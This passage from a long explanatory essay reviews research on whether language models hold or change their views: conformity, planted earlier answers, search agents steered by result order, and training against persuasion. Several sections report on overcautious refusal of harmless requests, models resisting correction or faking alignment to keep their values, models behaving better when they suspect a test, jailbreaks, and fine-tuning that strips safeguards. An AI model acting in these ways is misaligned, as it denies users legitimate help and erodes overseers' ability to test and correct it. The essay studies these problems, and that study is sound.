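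Calling a view the model's own seems to make the model more likely to adopt it, but not more likely to keep it. GPT-4o kept 23% to 32% of the views it adopted, whether the prompt had presented them as its own, as something to consider or as other people's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o adopted few of the views attributed to "some people", and those few were probably easier for it to accept in the first place.

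### One ally against a majority

Wang and Koch also tested seven of the models in groups. Each model judged a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself and then judged again. The researchers told the copies which positions to defend, so that between zero and three of them supported the model's original answer. The table shows how often the probability of that answer fell below 50%.

| Model | Three allies | Two allies, one opponent | One ally, two opponents | Three opponents |
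|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 10% | 3% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 17% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | 66% | 85% | 93% |

A single ally made the five larger models much less likely to give up their answers, as it did for Asch's participants. GPT-5.4 gave up its answer 60% of the time when everyone disagreed and 19% when it had one ally. The two smaller models gave way more often with each additional opponent, although two models are too few to show that size is the reason.

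The changes in the first column are surprising, because a model with three allies has no opponents to give in to. Allies only had to be on the same side of the scale, so some of these changes were probably moves to a neighbouring position. The other columns therefore also include changes other than giving in to opponents.

It is also unclear whether models held their position because they had an ally or because of the ally's arguments. Asch's actors only named a line, but these allies argued for the model's view. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the ally agree without giving a reason. If the model then gave in as often as it did alone, the arguments had protected it.

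### Source and evidence

In *Confident but Conflicted*, the study with 12 health claims, Qi and Lerman tested whether models give way more to a large trial than to a rumour, as a sensible reader should. Each model rated a claim on a seven-point scale and wrote a statement contradicting its own view. The prompt then showed the model its earlier rating and reasoning, along with the contradicting statement, now attributed to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The supposed evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a randomised trial with 8,200.

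The models hardly changed their positions on clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. They were easier to sway on claims that exaggerated something real, or that were reasonable but too absolute, such as that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no further benefit. This fits Wang and Koch's results on facts and Gemma's results on even numbers. Models seem to resist best when they know the answer, whether or not they have already said it.

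Qi and Lerman scored each model by dividing how far its rating moved by the combined strength of the source and the evidence. A model whose rating moves two steps when a Reddit user cites a pilot study scores 2, but the same move scores 0.125 when the World Health Organization cites a large trial. High scores partly reflect how far a model's rating moves in response to weak sources.

On the claim that a ketogenic diet makes calorie counting largely unnecessary, Grok-3 seems to have responded to the disagreement itself more than to the reasons for it, like Gemma with the coin-toss adviser. Judging by its scores, it moved about two steps whether a Reddit user cited the pilot study or a professor cited the large trial. GPT-4o was influenced more by who was speaking. When the evidence was weak, it moved further for a more prestigious source in about three-quarters of comparisons. But each model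 had written its own opposing statements, so differences between the models may partly reflect how persuasive those statements were.

### Who writes the record?

A person can usually remember what they said yesterday, but a user can type a false account of a model's earlier views into its context window. People who run a model themselves can also write its earlier replies. They can then exploit the model's tendency to stand by an earlier answer, because it may defend a position it never took.

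People can also defend choices they never made. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred the face now in front of them. The researchers needed a conjuring trick to get people to defend a choice they hadn't made, but a single sentence was enough for GPT-4o.

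Newer models are less likely to accept false claims about their own views. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 2.5 7B adopted 80% to 100% of the views that Wang and Koch falsely attributed to them, compared with 12% to 42% for the other five models. Size and training may both help. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models and found that larger models, and those trained to be assistants, were less likely to accept a user's stated belief over what they had learned in training.

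Some models can also partly recognise their own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models continue replies written by themselves and by one another. Every model was more certain of the next word when the text was its own. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with size. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some recent models can tell that someone else wrote part of their side of a conversation when asked, though they rarely mention it unprompted.

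Newer models have not improved in every way. GPT-5.4 gave in to three opponents more often than GPT-4o did, and it kept planted views after a counterargument about as often as GPT-4o did. A model that ignores a false claim about its previous answer may also ignore a true one, and so answer less consistently.

A model would not need the record to stay consistent if it reached the same judgement afresh each time. Gemma nearly did so on the even numbers, where it could check the answer itself. On hard questions about latitude, GPT-4o changed 35% of its hidden answers even when it was given no advice, so its consistency on answers like these depended mostly on the record.

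## Can models avoid information that challenges them?

People can protect their views by choosing what to read, though they do this less than one might expect. A language model has far less choice, because other people write its prompts and select nearly all of its training data. It has the most choice when it searches for information itself. In one experiment where the user suggested a wrong answer, two of nine models searched mainly for evidence that supported it, and a third usually did not open the opposing evidence. These choices made all three easier to mislead.

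### How strong is the human preference?

Selective exposure is the preference for information that agrees with what one already thinks. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies in which people chose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. On average, people preferred supportive information by 0.36 of a standard deviation. If preferences follow a bell curve, about 64% of people lean towards supportive information and the other 36% towards challenging information. With a preference of this size, people would still read a good deal that challenges them.

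People can prefer information that agrees with them without being defensive. Someone who is sure that vaccines work may skip an article against them just to save time. Hart and colleagues therefore distinguished a defence motive, the wish to feel right, from an accuracy motive, the wish to hold correct views. They then looked at which conditions strengthened or weakened the preference.

The preference was stronger when a view mattered to people's values, when they held it with conviction and when they were more closed-minded. It was weaker when something had supported their view just before they chose, and when they were confident in their view. If people were only saving time, confident people would be expected to show a stronger preference, because they have the least to learn from the other side. The preference may therefore be strongest in people who care about a view but doubt that it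 would survive a challenge.

The accuracy motive could reverse the preference. People preferred opposing information when it would help them reach a goal, as a lawyer might when preparing for a trial. However, a meta-analysis mostly compares studies that differ in several ways at once, so it can't separate the two motives as cleanly as a single experiment could.

### Choosing the news

People seem to seek agreement more than they avoid disagreement. In *Echo chambers online?*, Garrett (2009) recruited 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, one left-wing and one right-wing. Each reader saw the headlines, sources and opening lines of five recent stories on a topic such as gay marriage, and marked the ones they wanted to read. They then had 15 minutes to read while software recorded how long each story stayed open.

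Readers were modestly more likely to choose a story if they expected it to support their opinion, and only marginally less likely if they expected it to challenge their opinion. Garrett found no sign that disagreement made them abandon a story once they had opened it. They spent longer on stories that contained opposing opinions, perhaps because they were looking for flaws.

But these readers had already picked a partisan site, and in the study they chose among stories that a news search had found from many outlets. They may do much of their filtering earlier, when they decide which outlets to visit.

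More recent work on health information suggests that the wish for reassurance can compete with the wish to be right. In the experiment in *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022), people who faced a suggested threat to their health chose more positive information, possibly even when it contradicted their own opinion. The researchers call this conclusion tentative.

### What can a model choose?

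A model can't skip a prompt the way a reader skips a headline, and it doesn't choose its training data unless developers let it write or filter the examples. Maiya and colleagues, for instance, trained models on thousands of texts that the models had written themselves. A model that writes or filters its training data could in principle leave out whatever conflicts with its character, but the developer still writes the instructions and can inspect the results.

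Models most often disengage from material by refusing a request, but a refusal comes too late to count as avoidance, because the model has already processed the request and the text stays in the context window. A refusal can still help. It adds a reply in the default character, and the model doesn't write an essay that would shift its stated view.

Refusing may also influence the other party. Geng and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's frequent refusals in their persuasion experiments made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful. In that case the refusal worked as a counterargument, which is closer to defending a position than to avoiding a challenge.

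### Ending a conversation

Some models can also leave a conversation. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (August 2025), Anthropic announced that these two models could end chats in its consumer apps. They may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive conversation have failed, or when the user asks them to. They are not supposed to end one when someone may be about to hurt themselves or others.

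Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters morally, which it considers highly uncertain. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it had the option. Anthropic expected that almost no users would notice the feature, even when discussing very controversial subjects.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and banned "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty towards its models. The ban doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback or model testing, according to CBS News's *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The ban took effect on 12 November, and Claude may now end extreme conversations in its coding tool as well as the chat app, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

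These rules allow a model to end an abusive conversation, but not one in which an argument is slowly changing the model's views. Even if the rules allowed that, leaving would protect a model less than it protects a person, because under the 2025 design the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message.

### Research instead of assigned reading

A model has more control over what it reads when it works as a search agent, writing its own queries and choosing which results to open. Geng and colleagues compared assigned reading of 14 political works with research, in which models searched the web for the same topics and wrote a report. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated views after research, compared with 13.5% after reading. Grok 4 changed 10.8% after research and 27.2% after reading.

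All six models changed fewer of their stated views after research than after reading, but the difference was small for some. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, changed 10.1% of its stated views after research and 12.2% after reading. The rate at which models changed their actions was nearly the same in both conditions. GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its actions after research and 10.1% after reading, and Grok 4 changed slightly more of its actions after research.

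In the reading condition, a model could take in up to 80,000 words of an author's own argument. The research agents mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, which Geng and colleagues attribute to copyright limits set by model providers. A summary loses much of the original's rhetoric, and a web search on a topic such as Project 2025 probably brings up critics as well as supporters. Given these differences, we can't conclude that the agents protected their views by choosing agreeable sources.

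The content of a text may matter more than its length. In a separate test, Grok 4 read only the sentences from three conservative works that were most relevant to ten survey questions. Reading ten sentences per question changed 77% of its answers, compared with 90% for the full texts. The results don't show which sources the research agents skipped, which a test of selective exposure has to measure.

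The research condition provides a rough check on noise. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated views after research, so its answers to these questions can't vary much at random, and reading probably caused most of the 13.5% that changed in the reading condition. Its actions changed at nearly the same rate in both conditions, which suggests that those changes were mostly noise.

### Do agents look for agreement?

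Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the closest direct test in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built 200 small collections of very short documents about invented people and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each collection held three documents supporting the right answer to a question, three supporting a wrong one, and some unrelated material. An agent could search or open a document up to eight times in total before answering.

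In some trials the user suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how often each agent's searches returned at least one document supporting the right answer, and how often the agent opened one. The last column gives the resulting fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Found, no guess | Found, wrong guess | Opened, no guess | Opened, wrong guess | Fall in accuracy |
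|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 20.5% | 75.5% | 20.5% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 34.5% | 75.5% | 33.0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 25.5% | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 67.5% | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 75.0% | None detected |
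| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | 80.5% | 76.5% | 78.0% | None detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% | None detected |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence, while Qwen3-Next usually found it but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but in 45% of those trials it apparently still gave the user's guess as its answer. The three larger Claude models searched and answered about equally well with or without the user's guess.

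Much of GPT-5.6 Luna's problem may be how it phrased its searches. When the prompt included a wrong guess, 79% of its queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% otherwise. The search tool matched keywords, so queries containing that name tended to return documents supporting it. When Luna did open evidence against the guess, it seldom sided with the user. Telling it to look for evidence against the leading answer raised its accuracy by 30 points, and an instruction would probably have helped less if Luna had been trying to avoid the truth.

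These agents were also following someone else's view. They may have treated the user's guess as evidence, or they may tend to agree with users. When the guess was right, following it usually improved accuracy. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects on accuracy were small and inconsistent. But the facts were invented, so these hypotheses were only guesses. People prefer supporting information most strongly when they hold a view with conviction, and the experiment didn't give the models any views of that kind.

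Models often choose tests that fit their own guesses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a game in which a player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. If the player guesses "rising even numbers" but the real rule is any rising sequence, trying 8, 10 and 12 gets a "yes" that fits the guess. Trying 1, 2 and 3 also gets a "yes", which shows that the guess is wrong.

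Across 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode, models made between 0.14 and 0.72 tests that contradicted their guess for every test that fitted it. Those that made more such tests tended to find the rule more often. Two prompts borrowed from research on people, including one to try an opposite example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in models that reasoned at length before answering. In models that didn't, one of the prompts lowered it from 19% to 13%.

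A model that tests examples that fit its guess isn't necessarily protecting the guess, because such a test can prove it wrong if the real rule is narrower. The game also involves no opinion that a model might have a reason to defend.

Political opinions would make a better test, but a model's preference for certain sources can be mistaken for agreement with their politics. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of articles with essentially the same content but different named sources. Several models strongly preferred certain sources, and these preferences helped explain why models tend to recommend left-leaning news. An agent that picks a left-leaning newspaper may therefore be relying on the newspaper's reputation, regardless of how the agent answers political questions. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), agents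 choosing products, hotels or research papers often chose a slightly worse item because it came from a favoured source.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents prefer sources that agree with a view they already hold. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model to hold opposite views on rent control, then let both choose from the same articles with the publishers' names removed. If each copy mostly opened articles that supported its own view, the publishers' reputations couldn't explain the difference.

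### Who steers the search?

Letting an agent choose its sources can make it easier to influence. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu kept the same documents on the first page of search results and swapped only the positions of the document with the right answer and the one with the wrong answer. In the nine models with reliable results, putting the wrong answer first made agents 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt it. When the models instead received all the evidence in full, the order made no detectable difference in nine of ten. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent could search or open documents only three times in total and could miss evidence that the models given everything had seen.

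Early results can also affect the rest of a search. An agent that first finds a supporting study may search for similar ones, open more of them and stop before it reaches the opposing evidence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, had two open models search collections of medical studies and scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. When the same studies were listed with the supporting ones first instead of the opposing ones, the average score of the studies the models read changed by 0.24.

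Selective exposure protects a person's views because those views guide what the person reads. In these experiments, the user's wording and the order of the search results did much to determine what the agent read. Someone can therefore try to change an agent's answer by getting a page to the top of its search results, without sending the agent a message.

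## Can models be made harder to reshape, and should they be?

Developers can train a model to resist many attempts to change its behaviour through conversation. One method cut the share of disguised harmful requests answered by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68% to 3%, but the model also refused more harmless requests. No method yet reliably stops someone who has a model's weights from retraining it. People disagree about how firm a model's character should be, because a model that resists strangers may also resist correction by its developers.

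### Resisting and accepting persuasion

A model that learns only to resist persuasion may also reject good corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained three versions of each of three open models. One version learned to resist persuasion, one learned to accept it, and a balanced version learned to do whichever led to the right answer.

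The training data came from two small models debating trivia questions. At each turn the researchers generated several possible replies, such as one that accepted the other model's answer and one that resisted it, and continued the debate from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the debate that followed it. Training then made the higher-scoring of two replies more likely. The balanced version was trained on equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting.

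The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In the misinformation test, another model argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the last two columns, a user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Version | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right answer | Accuracy before doubt | Accuracy after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 55% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
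| Accept only | 86% | 42% | 66% | 65% | 56% |
| Resist only | 15% | 51% | 14% | 44% | 43% |
| Balanced | 23% | 80% | 69% | 73% | 73% |

The original model lost almost half its accuracy when the user just expressed doubt. When trained only to resist, the model no longer had this problem, but it accepted right answers only 14% of the time. It also became less accurate overall, partly because it learned to refuse to answer in some training runs. The balanced version kept right answers far more often than the original and was slightly better at accepting them.

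Balanced training also helped when models worked together. When the original 70B model answered first in a debate with a weaker model, it often abandoned right answers in response to the weaker model's arguments. Balanced training largely prevented this.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether a balanced model would switch answers, mainly from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either side sounded made little difference. The model therefore seems to switch when it already gives the other answer a higher probability. This works for trivia, because a model can often recognise a right answer it failed to produce. It would probably work less well for a deep-seated mistake, because the model would give the correction a low probability. The researchers warn that resistance to persuasion could make models more "stubborn"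 and harder to control.

### When is an update right?

In a long conversation, a model also has to work out which messages should change its mind. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two kinds of puzzle in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*. One was a version of the three-number game that Jhaveri and colleagues used, but with the numbers fixed in advance. In the other, the model had to find a fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings. After each message, the model had to list every explanation that still fitted the evidence, and a program worked out the correct list.

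The model should keep its list when new evidence adds nothing, and change it when a message corrects earlier evidence. It should also ignore messages that contain no evidence, such as an authority figure insisting on an answer. The researchers trained models with a reward for each list:

reward = explanations in both lists / explanations in either list

If the correct list is A and B and the model answers A, B and C, the reward is 2/3. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed before and after training on the number puzzles alone.

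| Failure | Number puzzles, before | Number puzzles, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a list that should have stayed the same | 47% | 6% | 43% | 20% |
| Missed a correction | 60% | 8% | 63% | 21% |
| Gave in to irrelevant text | 84% | 19% | 95% | 35% |

These rates are high partly because a puzzle counted as failed if the model failed any one of several attempts at it. Training made the model much better at ignoring irrelevant text, even though the training examples contained none. Explaining the correct procedure in the prompt helped much less, and sometimes made the model worse.

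The model became both steadier and more responsive to corrections, so a developer doesn't always have to give up one to get the other. However, every correction in the puzzles was genuine and clearly labelled. In ordinary conversation, a user's "correction" may be a mistake or a trick. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback. Conversely, *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which models that were open to genuine evidence also risked dropping sound conclusions.

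Models can also miss a correction without resisting it. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still give out-of-date answers when a long record contains many changes. In smaller open models, the researchers could often find the current value in the activations even when the model answered with an old one. They attribute this to the old values, which together can attract more of the model's attention than the single new one.

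### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer as it would if the prompt contained no irrelevant pressure. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first recorded a model's replies to plain questions. They then added pressure to each question, such as a user's wrong suggestion or a role-play story that disguised a harmful request, and trained the model to give its original reply.

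They also tried matching the model's activations instead of its replies:

loss = average of ‖activations with pressure − activations without it‖²

The average covers every layer of the model and the closing words that both versions of the prompt share. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | Before training | Matching activations | Matching replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered disguised harmful requests, test 1 | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
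| Answered disguised harmful requests, test 2 | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Answered harmless requests that look harmful, test 1 | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Answered harmless requests that look harmful, test 2 | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |
| Resisted a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Matching replies gave much better protection against harmful requests but also caused more unnecessary refusals. The harmless requests were few and were written to look suspicious, so ordinary users would be refused less often. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce unnecessary refusals further. Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement. In Gemma 3 27B, either method raised resistance from 68% to about 80%.

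The same approach can protect a model's persona. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B up to 32 biographical facts that were each innocuous but together pointed to a particular person. They trained it on 200 examples with facts about Hitler and 200 ordinary instructions. When the training matched replies, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 personas tested, 43 of which had not appeared in training. This would mean a lower γ in the log-odds formula for in-context learning, since the model gives such facts less weight as evidence about who is speaking.

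Matching replies also stopped attacks in which a user writes the opening words of the model's reply. Matching internal activity was less reliable. It made the model's replies sound more frustrated when users kept rejecting its answers, whereas matching replies almost eliminated the frustration.

The method's main weakness is that it preserves whatever the model already does. If a model gives a bad reply to the plain question, consistency training will teach it to give that reply everywhere. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on harmful requests that the model refused when they were undisguised. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani that found consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment.

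Ordinary training may already make some models fairly consistent. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models personas, such as enthusiastic or cooperative, then presented them with false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 15% to 20% of the claims whatever its persona. Amazon's Nova Lite agreed with 30% with no persona, 50% when told to be bold and enthusiastic, and 5% when told to be sceptical. Each figure is based on only 20 claims, so the rise from 30% to 50% could be due to chance.

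Zhang and colleagues recommend the sceptical persona as a defence. But every claim in this test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The resist-only version of Llama shows why a defence also needs to be tested on true claims.

### Two kinds of inoculation

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as they build up resistance to disease after a vaccine. He tested this with beliefs that his participants had rarely heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read weak arguments against the belief along with rebuttals, while others read only arguments in its favour. When they later read a strong attack on the belief, those who had read the rebuttals held on to it better. McGuire argued that a mild attack shows people that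 their belief is vulnerable, which gives them a reason to prepare a defence, and that the rebuttals give them practice.

Inoculation prompting shares the name but is a different process. It can be used when training examples teach a model something useful together with something unwanted. The developer adds to each example an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, trains the model, and then removes the instruction.

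Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. They also trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code, but the instruction almost completely prevented them from becoming misaligned on other subjects.

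Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. In fine-tuning, each example raises the model's score for the target word by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the model normally gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, and the instruction raises this to 90%. The increase is then proportional to 0.10 instead of 0.99, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

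Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), partly supports this explanation. They tested the method in four settings, including training on code that passed only the test shown in the prompt. Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. But inoculation also worked on one model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, even though no instruction made it cheat before training. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

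McGuire's participants met an opposing argument and became better at rejecting it. An inoculated model learns from the bad examples, but the instruction limits where it applies what it has learned. The process doesn't prepare the model to resist a later attack. The $20 payment in Festinger's experiment is a closer human comparison. Consistency training is more like McGuire's method, because the model practises a good reply to an attack.

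### Does the bad behaviour come back?

An inoculated model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction could bring misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already seen this in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code, which could give misaligned answers when told "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a later variant that marks bad behaviour with an invented token. It has a similar weakness, since negating the instruction often fails to prevent the behaviour.

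Other ways of repairing a model can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful replies. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22% of the time when the prompt asked it to format its answer like code. When they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, some misalignment still appeared in response to coding cues.

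These results weaken the evidence that about 140 examples of secure code restored GPT-4o's original character. The retraining may have removed misalignment from ordinary conversations but left some in situations that resemble the bad data. Still, the repairs made misalignment rarer, and consistency training may reduce what remains. After Gautam and colleagues applied it to inoculated versions of three open models, restoring the inoculation instruction caused almost no misalignment.

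### Protecting released weights

These methods don't stop anyone with the weights from training the model again. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes protections for models with published weights as immature.

Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model in a way that further training can't easily reverse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best such methods hold up for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data works better. In one study, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning it later as methods applied after pretraining did.

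Overcoming even this resistance may cost an attacker little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Its researchers knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

Filtering training data is also better suited to removing dangerous knowledge than to making a model's character harder to change. A model can do most jobs with little training data about pathogens, but it needs examples of how cruel and dishonest people talk to understand novels or recognise fraud. Once it has learned from those examples, fine-tuning can make it more likely to talk the same way.

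Keeping a model's weights private makes it harder to reshape, but not if customers can fine-tune it freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private. The company that runs the fine-tuning service can inspect the uploaded examples, test the resulting model, and turn customers away.

### Firm values or openness to correction?

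Some researchers want models to hold certain values firmly, even against their own developers. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group, possibly including the leaders of an AI company, could use obedient models to seize power. They want developers to train models to refuse to help. The refusal would be useless if those leaders could talk the model out of it. They might also train it out, so this safeguard works only if other people can check how the company trains its models.

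Other researchers put openness to correction first. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, since it would then be less likely to achieve it. If developers get the goal wrong, they may be unable to fix it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong.

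The experiments on emergent misalignment support keeping models open to correction, because they show that training can change a model's character in ways that the trainer didn't intend and standard tests can miss. A model that resists change would keep any bad values it had acquired. If its values are good, leaving it open to correction does little harm as long as trustworthy people control it, so the argument is much weaker once anyone can download the weights.

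OpenAI and Anthropic both try to make a model's stability depend on who is asking. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and ranks those instructions above users' requests. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to resist manipulation by users without undermining legitimate correction by Anthropic.

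### Can a model tell who is asking?

A model can't check anyone's identity on its own. When a company runs the model, its software can label text as coming from the company, a business customer or a user, so the model can treat "I work for OpenAI" in a user's message as only a user's claim. But the labels don't show whether someone has stolen a customer's account. And a person who runs the model on their own computer can write all of the text, including the part that supposedly comes from the developer.

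A model should usually disregard claims of authority that it can't verify, because most of them are probably false. Suppose users claim to be the developer falsely in 10,000 conversations and truthfully in ten. Accepting every claim makes sense only if a genuine correction does at least 1,000 times as much good as a false one does harm. Models don't yet disregard these claims reliably. In the puzzles that Xu and colleagues used, appeals to authority did more damage than any other irrelevant text.

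A model can ignore claims of authority and still accept corrections. It can often check a factual correction against evidence, whoever supplied it, and developers can change its character by fine-tuning it, without having to persuade it. A model could therefore refuse every attempt to change its values in conversation and still be open to retraining, which removes much of the conflict between stability and correction. An exception is a model that recognises when it is being trained and behaves as its trainers want in order to keep its existing values. In that case, firmer values could make correction harder.

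Fine-tuning has the same effect whoever does it, so a model can't be made to accept its developer's fine-tuning but resist a thief's. Only people can keep the thief out, by protecting the weights and controlling who may train them. Once the weights are published, a model trained to change its character only for certain users will behave that way only until someone retrains it. Making the weights resist all further training wouldn't solve this, because the developer couldn't correct the model either without keeping an unprotected copy.

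Developers also have trouble checking whether a model behaves as intended, because it may behave more steadily when it suspects a test than it does in ordinary use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A model might also accept correction more readily when it thinks someone is watching. Developers could better estimate a model's ordinary behaviour by comparing test results with real conversations. They could also add cues from its training data to the tests, as Dubiński and colleagues did.
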